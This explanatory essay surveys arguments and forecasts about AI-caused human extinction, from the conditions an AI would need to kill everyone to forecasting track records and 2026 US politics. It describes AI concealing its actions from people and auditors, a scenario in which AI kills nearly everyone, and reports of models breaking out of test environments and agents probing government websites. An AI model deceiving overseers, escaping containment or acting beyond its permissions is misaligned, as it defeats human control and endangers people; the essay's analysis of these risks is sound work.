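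They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to, and they looked at nuclear war, engineered disease and changes to the climate. People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, so the team thought that even the worst nuclear war would probably leave survivors. They couldn't rule out extinction by the other two means, though either would be immensely difficult to bring about. From these cases they derived four things an AI would need:

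- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without human support after society began to collapse.

According to the team, an AI that lacked any one of the four conditions would fail to cause extinction, but Vermeer thinks developers could plausibly create one that met all four, perhaps unintentionally. Governments can watch for these conditions and try to block them without agreeing on how likely extinction is. The first condition is the weakest, since Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would kill everyone without aiming at extinction. The other three are more useful, because an AI that killed everyone as a side effect of another plan would probably need them too. The team also examined only known threats, and a superintelligence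 might find others.

### Claims that people can test

Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones, because milestones come often enough for forecasters to build up a record. But a good resolution criterion is hard to choose. When they wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus had collectively put the probability of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96 per cent. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate but thought it meant little for policy, since exam results don't even show whether AI can replace workers.

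A good test therefore needs a criterion that is both precise and close to what people are arguing about. The disputes over Carlsmith's chain, the Mechanize essay and RAND's conditions suggest several:

| Disputed claim | What people could measure |
|---|---|
| Repairs to weaker systems carry over to stronger ones | How often a repaired fault returns when developers train a more capable model in the same way |
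| Training produces lasting goals that nobody intended | Whether a model pursues the same unrequested aim across unrelated tasks |
| AI can hide what it is doing | How often auditors catch a model that researchers have told to conceal a harmless task |
| AI can operate without people | How much of chip-making and electricity supply runs without human labour |
| Unwanted power-seeking does serious damage | Whether total losses pass a fixed sum well below Carlsmith's $1 trillion |

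The first claim could be scored like an ordinary forecast. An independent laboratory could agree to test a new model by the end of next year, and count a fault as having returned if it appears in more than 5 per cent of trials. A pessimist might give this a probability of 70 per cent and an optimist 20 per cent. If the fault returns, the pessimist scores 0.09 and the optimist 0.64, where lower is better. If it doesn't, the pessimist scores 0.49 and the optimist 0.04. People would survive either outcome, so they could check the forecasts against the result. One result could be luck, but twenty such questions a year would soon give both sides a track record.

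## How earlier predictions about AI turned out

Since at least 1950, people have predicted when machines would be able to think. That year, Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 computers would fool judges into taking them for human 30 per cent of the time. Enough of the predicted dates have passed to assess both enthusiasts and sceptics, although few predictions included a probability or a rule for deciding whether they had come true. Enthusiasts have a longer record because they were more willing to name years.

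### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge claimed in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. By 2023, no machine outdid people across the board. Even if the "means" existed by then and only needed more chips, the prediction is at best half right because it depends so much on that vague word. Vinge also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range that ends in about four years. He was right about the early limit, which wasn't trivial, since Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints the talk with comments from 2003, in which he stood by the range.

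Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. In 1993 he thought that, in that case, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design work. Processor clock speeds did stall around 2005, but total computing power kept growing because engineers made many processors work in parallel. In the later comments he gave what he had come to consider the strongest objection, that people might build powerful enough hardware but never manage to organise the software. He advised readers to watch large software projects and attempts to apply biological ideas to massively parallel machines. The second suggestion was good, since today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks that companies train on thousands of chips at once.

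Vinge also proposed, half-jokingly, a law for a world without a singularity, in which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. The logarithmic trend that Ruan and colleagues found in language models resembles this law. By Vinge's criterion, the trend is evidence against a singularity, though the result depends on the scale used to measure ability.

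### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil made far more predictions than Vinge, and the dates he set for many of them have passed. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged only three wrong.

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to rate 172 statements from the same book on a five-point scale. Nine people responded, and a separate group did the same through the volunteering site Youtopia. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019* reports how other volunteers later rated 105 statements about 2019.

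| Year predicted | Marked by | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia group | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | Later volunteers | 24% | 67% |

(Kurzweil called the remaining 12 per cent of his predictions partly correct. The volunteers could not decide about most of the rest of theirs.)

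Much of the gap comes from how people read the predictions. Kurzweil wrote that computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009. He marked this as correct because people wore iPods pinned to their blouses and carried smartphones in their pockets. He also predicted telephones that translated speech. No such product was on sale in June 2009, but several were by December, and he argued that his predictions were for decades, not single years. That is generous, but marking the prediction simply false would ignore how soon the products appeared.

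Counts of the book's predictions also differ. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes an earlier self-assessment in which Kurzweil counted 108 and judged 102 of them entirely or essentially correct. Armstrong's list treated as two separate predictions the claim that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys and the remark that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil one correct prediction out of two.

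The independent scores are still respectable, because many of the predictions were specific and a random guess about technology ten years ahead would usually be wrong. But nobody has scored another forecaster's list from 1999 in the same way, so it's hard to say how much better he did than any other well-informed engineer would have.

Kurzweil's record was clearly worse after twenty years than after ten. The volunteers who marked his predictions for 2019 all rejected his claims that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that artificial touch would be fully convincing. They gave their best mark to the prediction that a human underclass would still exist. He defends himself by saying that he claims to predict the price and capacity of information technology, not which products will succeed. This distinction is reasonable and helps defend his forecast of how much computing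 $1,000 will buy in 2045, but it does much less to defend his claim that people will merge with the machines.

Kurzweil's most famous remaining prediction is that a computer will pass a valid Turing test in 2029. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it had been told to adopt a persona. That result doesn't meet the terms of Kurzweil's bet on 2029, which requires two-hour interviews. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a sceptical guide, objects that a machine could pass by deceiving judges and still lack general intelligence, so Kurzweil may be wrong about what passing shows even if his prediction comes true.

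### Always twenty years away

Vinge and Kurzweil are only two forecasters, and two others could be chosen to make the record look better or worse. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint when the prediction gave a range.

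Experts' predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years from the time of writing, which appeared in 21 of the 62 predictions Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the other 33. A date in that range is near enough to make the work sound important, but the person who predicted it may have retired before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the rumour that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. It seems to be false, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

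Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts did no better than anyone else, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The study had instead used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups, so the study had partly compared people with themselves. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

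Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Of the people working specifically on AGI, 54 per cent put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 per cent of other AI researchers, 47 per cent of futurists and 13 per cent of everyone else. Half of that last group put it more than 75 years away. The numbers are small, and the difference between the groups doesn't show who is right, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose it as a career.

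Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed by 2012. They had also tended to give a date about twenty years away, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a sign that newer predictions suffered from the same biases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who says "twenty years" every year will be wrong for decades and then, if AGI ever arrives, right. Armstrong and Sotala take a better reason for distrust from research on expertise. Experts do well at tasks that repeat and give quick feedback, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather, and nobody predicting when the first AGI will arrive has had any feedback. People can often estimate how long steady work will take, but they can't predict when a new insight will come.

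### The sceptics' record

From 1956 to 2012, sceptics were right that human-level AI was not about to arrive. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose proposal gave artificial intelligence its name, hoped to make a significant advance on one or more of the field's problems in a single summer. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that programs made of explicit rules would stall, because much human skill doesn't consist of following rules. He was largely right about the methods of his time. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes both predictions among its five case studies.

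Sceptics have done worse since language models arrived. Alexander says that Pinker has doubted since 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 they disagreed about whether larger models would stop making blunders such as failing to add one trophy to two. Alexander expected that they would, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, and GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

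Pinker's opponent gave this account during their dispute, and Pinker's remarks had no dates or thresholds. The guess about blunders was specific enough to check, and it was wrong. The doubt about exponential improvement can't be checked until someone specifies what is supposed to be growing. Some abilities improved faster than Pinker expected, but that doesn't refute his main argument that intelligence is many abilities and not one. Still, a reader who had used that argument to predict what AI could do by 2026 would have expected too little.

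Benchmarks have embarrassed cautious people as well. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024, the leading models solved under 2 per cent of them. The mathematician Terence Tao expected such problems to resist AI for several years at least. Epoch AI added a still harder tier in July 2025, on which the best score was about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. (Epoch AI had corrected the set in between and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but that can't explain a gap of this size.)

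El Louadi's sceptical case in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) is easier to check because it refers to a particular date. He wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed sustained recursive self-improvement and that people still conceived every major advance in AI design. The first claim has held up. Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 that AI did much more of their research but people still directed it, and Cunningham and colleagues found the feedback loops too weak to sustain themselves. His description of current models as "narrow" has held up less well, since a single model now writes software, proves theorems and translates.

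El Louadi also argues that AI research shows diminishing returns. Yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. Even a rise from 88 to 91.6 per cent removes 30 per cent of the remaining errors. The smaller gains therefore can't show whether AI progress was slowing.

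The roboticist Rodney Brooks has been more careful than most people on either side. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, Brooks (2019) began scoring predictions he had made a year earlier about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates that run to 2050. For many of them, he gave a year before which the event would not happen. He predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would come no earlier than 2048. That is admirably clear, but the prediction counts as right so far in every year without such a robot, whereas Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 could all be judged once that year arrived.

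### The 2022 tournament

Grading individuals' predictions after the fact leaves too much room to choose which predictions count and to reinterpret them. A tournament sets the questions in advance. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting ordinary questions about politics and economics.

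According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the median expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe of any kind, which is less severe than extinction, it gives 20 per cent for experts and 9 per cent for superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the disagreement was sharpest on long-run threats from AI and persisted even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

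By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, but both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to AI doing at least as well as it did.

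| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level Olympiad scores in July 2025. If each group had entered its average probabilities as forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score on these four questions would have been 0.82 and the experts' 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time. But the four questions aren't independent, because they all turned out as they did for the same reason: language models improved much faster than people expected in 2022. It is therefore fairer to say that both groups made one large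 mistake, and that the superforecasters' was larger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* draws the same contrast between the groups.

### What a median hides

A median is the middle answer when answers are sorted from lowest to highest. If five experts give extinction chances of 0.1, 0.25, 3, 12 and 50 per cent, the median is 3 per cent and the mean is about 13. The median stays at 3 even if the highest answer rises from 50 to 99. In the tournament, the experts' median was also 3 per cent, but the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent.

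Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has run larger surveys of researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5 per cent in one version of the question, and 10 per cent in another that mentioned people's inability to control AI. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

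The wording mattered even more for dates. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The 50 per cent date for every occupation was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and a gap of 69 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The date for tasks had also moved 13 years earlier since the 2022 survey, much more than a single year would normally justify.

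The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel as well. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI, AI has to beat all but the best tenth of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. A forecaster who also allows a one-in-five chance of no AGI this century has an overall median later than 2050, which a headline that gives only the year leaves out. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, as in 2022.

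### "AI 2027"

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Alexander wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project in April 2025, mixes a story with claims that people can check. Pinker calls it a forecast and quotes the worse of its endings, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. He also reports that 2027 was the authors' modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

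It is easy to confuse a forecast's mode, the single most likely year, with its median, the year by which the total probability reaches 50 per cent. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 15 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 12 per cent in 2028, 10 in 2029, 8 in 2030 and 7 in 2031, with smaller chances after that. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2031. If 2027 passed without superhuman AI, a critic would be wrong to say that her forecast had failed, because she gave that year only a 15 per cent chance. She would be partly to blame for the confusion, though, if she had put 2027 in the forecast's title.

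*AI 2027* predicted that AI agents in mid-2025 would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and 65 per cent on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use. By August 2025 the best published scores were about 75 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and well under 65 per cent on OSWorld. Agents were improving, as predicted, but more slowly. In early 2026 the *AI 2027* team graded its own claims about 2025. It estimated that progress on the measurable items had been very roughly 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and judged that most of its qualitative descriptions were on track.

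In the story, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, that would take 35 months, until around March 2028. This calculation assumes that the pace stays at 65 per cent, but in the story AI increasingly speeds up its own development. The delay could shrink if that feedback is strong, or grow if it's weak.

The chapters that matter most for extinction are much harder to check. No benchmark shows whether an AI is only pretending to share its makers' aims, and if the worse ending came true, nobody would be left to check it. Accurate predictions about coding would make the scenario more credible on coding, and perhaps on the speed of AI research, but they would be little evidence about whether AIs will turn on people.

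### Why time horizons are hard to read now

The forecast based much of its timing on METR's time horizons. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time people needed. The agent's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours or that it can be relied on for an afternoon's work.

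This measure is unusually good for settling arguments because it has a natural unit and no ceiling at 100 per cent. METR's figures in January 2026 put GPT-4, from 2023, at about four minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. But a test needs tasks that the best systems sometimes fail. In May 2026 METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that its current tasks gave unreliable figures above that.

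Longer tasks are expensive to add. If a task takes a specialist four weeks (160 hours) and METR wants ten people to attempt it, it must pay for 1,600 hours of skilled work to add one point to the curve. Long projects also tend to have vaguer goals, so it is harder to judge whether an agent has succeeded. The measure is therefore becoming less precise just as AI reaches the task lengths on which *AI 2027* and its critics disagree most. As a result, it can be hard to tell from a chart whether progress has sped up or the estimate has become less reliable.

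### Near questions and extinction

So far, the people who forecast the next few years more accurately have not consistently held one view of extinction risk. In the 2022 tournament, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions, but the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. On the AI questions alone, the experts, who were more worried, were less surprised by the results. But Longterm Wiki reports that the participants who best predicted one another's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk, though they may only have had a good sense of what the group thought.

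The experts predicted the AI results better than the superforecasters did, which is a reason to trust them more about how fast AI will advance. If the four results count as one surprise, the experts gave it a probability of about 25 per cent and the superforecasters about 10. A reader who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about the pace of AI should now favour the experts by roughly 72 to 28 (24.6 / (24.6 + 9.7) ≈ 0.72).

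However, an extinction estimate depends on more than the pace of AI progress. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38 per cent by giving superintelligence a 40 per cent chance of arriving this century, and extinction a 0.95 per cent chance if it does. If she became certain that it would arrive, her estimate would rise to only 0.95 per cent, less than a third of the experts' 3 per cent. Most of the disagreement in this example is about what a superintelligence would do and whether people could control it, and none of the four AI results in the table measured either.

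## What extinction talk does to public attention, policy and companies

People react to talk of extinction even without a reliable estimate of the risk. Some critics object to such talk whatever the true risk is, because they say it distracts the public and governments from harm AI already does and benefits the companies that build AI.

James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes both charges. He points to Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their routes and monitor their toilet breaks, and to content moderators who view child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter it. Labour law and limits on surveillance would help these people. Instead, he argues, governments set up taskforces for machines that don't exist, philanthropists pay for research on them, and young academics take up that research because it is funded.

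El Louadi lists three effects of treating speculative risks like observed ones. Governments spend money on controlling something nobody has built. The largest firms pass themselves off as the only credible experts on safety, and so escape antitrust and privacy rules. The public accepts present harm as necessary to prevent an apocalypse.

Some critics say that extinction warnings help AI companies commercially by making them seem powerful. O'Sullivan argues that a company building "humanity's last invention" can ask investors to overlook its lack of steady profits. Its warnings also make it look indispensable, because it can say that someone less careful will win the race if it slows down. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of very clever men whose inventions are dangerous because they are so brilliant.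 He thinks these men now seem to believe the myth, so his criticism would apply even if every warning were sincere.

Good, Vinge and Bostrom all published their warnings before OpenAI existed, so Ball's subtitle, which calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself", is wrong about where the story began. But AI companies have given the idea far more publicity than philosophers could.

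### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction talk distracts individuals from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant saw five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

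Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The P value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. (They registered 69 in advance. With the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four of those would pass by luck alone even if the headlines did nothing.)

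| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
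| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. Only one of the seven results on present harms was negative, a fall of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale that nearly reached statistical significance. It did not recur in the third study, which had more participants and had each of them rate more statements. Weighting the two studies equally gives an average fall of about 0.16 points. Participants also thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

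The paper's title is a little too strong. Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" draw attention away from present ones.

### Which warnings move people

Participants in those experiments could give every danger the highest rating. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) instead made people choose between messages. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times.

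Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, whose results also varied least from one message to another. Messages about existential risk did worst. According to the paper's abstract, they did worst in every demographic group, but in the results section they rank fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates who believe the extinction risk is real and want the public to demand policies against it. The result was partly unwelcome to them, but it supports their recommended strategy of campaigning on jobs and children first. To explain it, they suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but they concede that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms explain reactions to AI. The method also only ranks messages against one another,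 so the message in last place might still persuade people. People may also say that a message would make them sign a petition without going on to sign one.

Their data on Google searches support the same conclusion. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the well-publicised extinction warnings of 2023, then rose in August 2025 after news coverage of a 16-year-old's suicide that his family linked to a chatbot. If most people pay so little attention to extinction, it can't be distracting them much. But officials and donors may react differently, and O'Sullivan's charge is mainly about them.

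### Budgets and legislative time

People can worry about several risks at once, but regulators have limited staff and parliaments have limited sitting days. A legislator could worry about biased software as much as before and still spend their only free afternoon on superintelligence. Survey experiments cannot detect this shift in attention. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

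Swoboda and colleagues found little support in politicians' actions for the claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. O'Sullivan cites the same order as evidence of distraction, because its strongest requirements applied to very large models and future ones. Both describe the order accurately, but they disagree about whether mentioning a harm in a policy counts as attention to it or whether somebody must also have a duty to prevent it.

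A few selected laws can't settle this, and one of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. Counting grants, inspectors and hearing days before and after 2023 would give better evidence, but people could still disagree about the result. Suppose a committee used to spend 12 days a year on AI, all on present harms, and now spends 30, including 12 on extinction. The share for present harms has fallen from 100 to 60 per cent, but the time has risen from 12 days to 18. O'Sullivan would presumably ask how many of the 12 days on extinction the committee would have spent on workers if nobody had mentioned extinction. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare the committee with those in similar legislatures where extinction never became a prominent topic.

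Some measures would help with both kinds of harm. Trippenbach and colleagues list testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. An auditor who checks whether a chatbot encourages suicide could also check whether it deceives its developers, though the two tests need different skills. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign about children might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

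### From a one-sentence statement to the US Senate

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and the heads of AI companies signed it. That September European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted it to the European Parliament. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the question of extinction risk also reached the White House and Downing Street before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. In an editorial, *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

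In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had required developers of the largest AI models to share safety information with the government.

Talk of extinction returned to American politics on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. Both meant future systems. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

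The political response was quick but divided. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes one House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". *AI extinction risk* (The Korea Daily, 2026) reported that Pentagon officials dismissed the warnings as a recurring panic about data centres. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

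The White House preferred a voluntary accord, which Trump signed the same month with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reports that the accord relies largely on voluntary steps, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Extinction talk is a poor explanation for this outcome, even though it resembles the regulatory capture El Louadi described in leaving the companies most of the control. Trump opposes anything that might hold the industry back, and the politicians who took the warnings most seriously proposed to ban what the companies were trying to build.

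On 2 December Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech. He said he would reintroduce his legislation in January, when, according to WPXI, Democrats will retake Congress. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he spoke about lost jobs, privacy, children and democracy as well as human extinction. At least in this speech, warning of extinction did not stop him from discussing present harms. It is harder to say how a new department would divide its time between extinction risk and present harms.

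Sanders also mentioned 47 local votes on AI data centres in 2026. According to UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency*, only one vote in favour of building them passed. That fits Trippenbach and colleagues' findings, because a data centre at the edge of town is a very concrete AI issue.

### What the warnings earn and cost the companies

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies would exaggerate their products' dangers for profit, because tobacco and energy firms played theirs down and a frightened public is likely to demand more regulation. The comparison is imperfect, because being deadly doesn't make a cigarette more attractive, while a machine that could "hack anything", in Coxon's words, also sounds capable of a great deal of useful work. But Axios suggested that AI companies might regret their talk of world-changing technology when they sell shares to the public and have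 to win over people who hate AI.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees have to stay for six before they own their shares. "I left before any of my equity vested," he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He therefore couldn't profit from Anthropic shares by making its technology sound powerful. He did gain an audience, with more than 115 million views, which can also be valuable. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. His accusation that the company was gambling with people's lives was about the race between AI companies and the safety compromises Anthropic might make later.

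Hubinger's reply fits poorly with the theory that such warnings are advertising. While still working for Anthropic, he wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. A company that wants customers and governments to see it as humanity's responsible guardian would be unlikely to describe itself that way.

Anthropic selects its staff partly for their beliefs. Axios reported in August that Anthropic's job interviews include a question about putting the mission above the future share price. This selection makes it more likely that employees who warn of extinction mean it. It also makes their agreement with one another less informative, since people who thought the danger was nonsense would be less likely to apply or be hired.

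The companies have also delayed their own work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations after their models broke out of test environments and into real computer systems in the summer of 2026. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Such delays presumably cost a company sales and give its rivals time to catch up.

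However, they don't prove that its executives fear extinction. An airline that grounds its planes after a crash is protecting its passengers, but also its reputation and its defence in court. Withholding a product can also advertise it. In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 because of possible misuse, which made the model sound powerful even though it often wrote nonsense.

A company gives up less by calling for everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone. If all the companies pause together, each keeps its position relative to the others and saves money on chips. Shortly before Sanders's speech, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI all said that development should slow. Open letters from employees, such as "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026, can't bind their employers, but they make it harder for executives to tell lawmakers that only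 outsiders are worried.

### How to tell a warning from an advertisement

The most useful evidence is behaviour that would be likely if a warning were sincere and unlikely if it were promotion. Suppose an observer thinks the two explanations equally probable. If 90 per cent of sincere executives would sign a free statement about extinction, and so would 60 per cent of those who only wanted publicity, a signature raises the probability of sincerity to just 60 per cent. If 30 per cent of the sincere ones would halt a profitable project for months, compared with 5 per cent of the others, a halt raises it to about 86 per cent. (The percentages are invented, but they show why the 2023 statement told people so little about its corporate signatories.)

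Private conversations would be even better evidence, because executives should sound calmer in private than in public if the warnings are advertising. Coxon claims the opposite. In posts quoted by NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he wrote that many executives choose sensible phrases for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately". That is one person's account, but a court or a congressional committee could check it by obtaining internal emails. Lobbying records would also help, because a company that fears its own models should support rules that bind it as tightly as its smaller rivals, even when those rules threaten one of its releases.

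None of this would show whether AI will kill anyone. Sincere people can be wrong, as Ball thinks these people are, and a company can profit from a true warning. But governments need to know how far to trust the companies, because they rely on them for much of what they know about the newest models.

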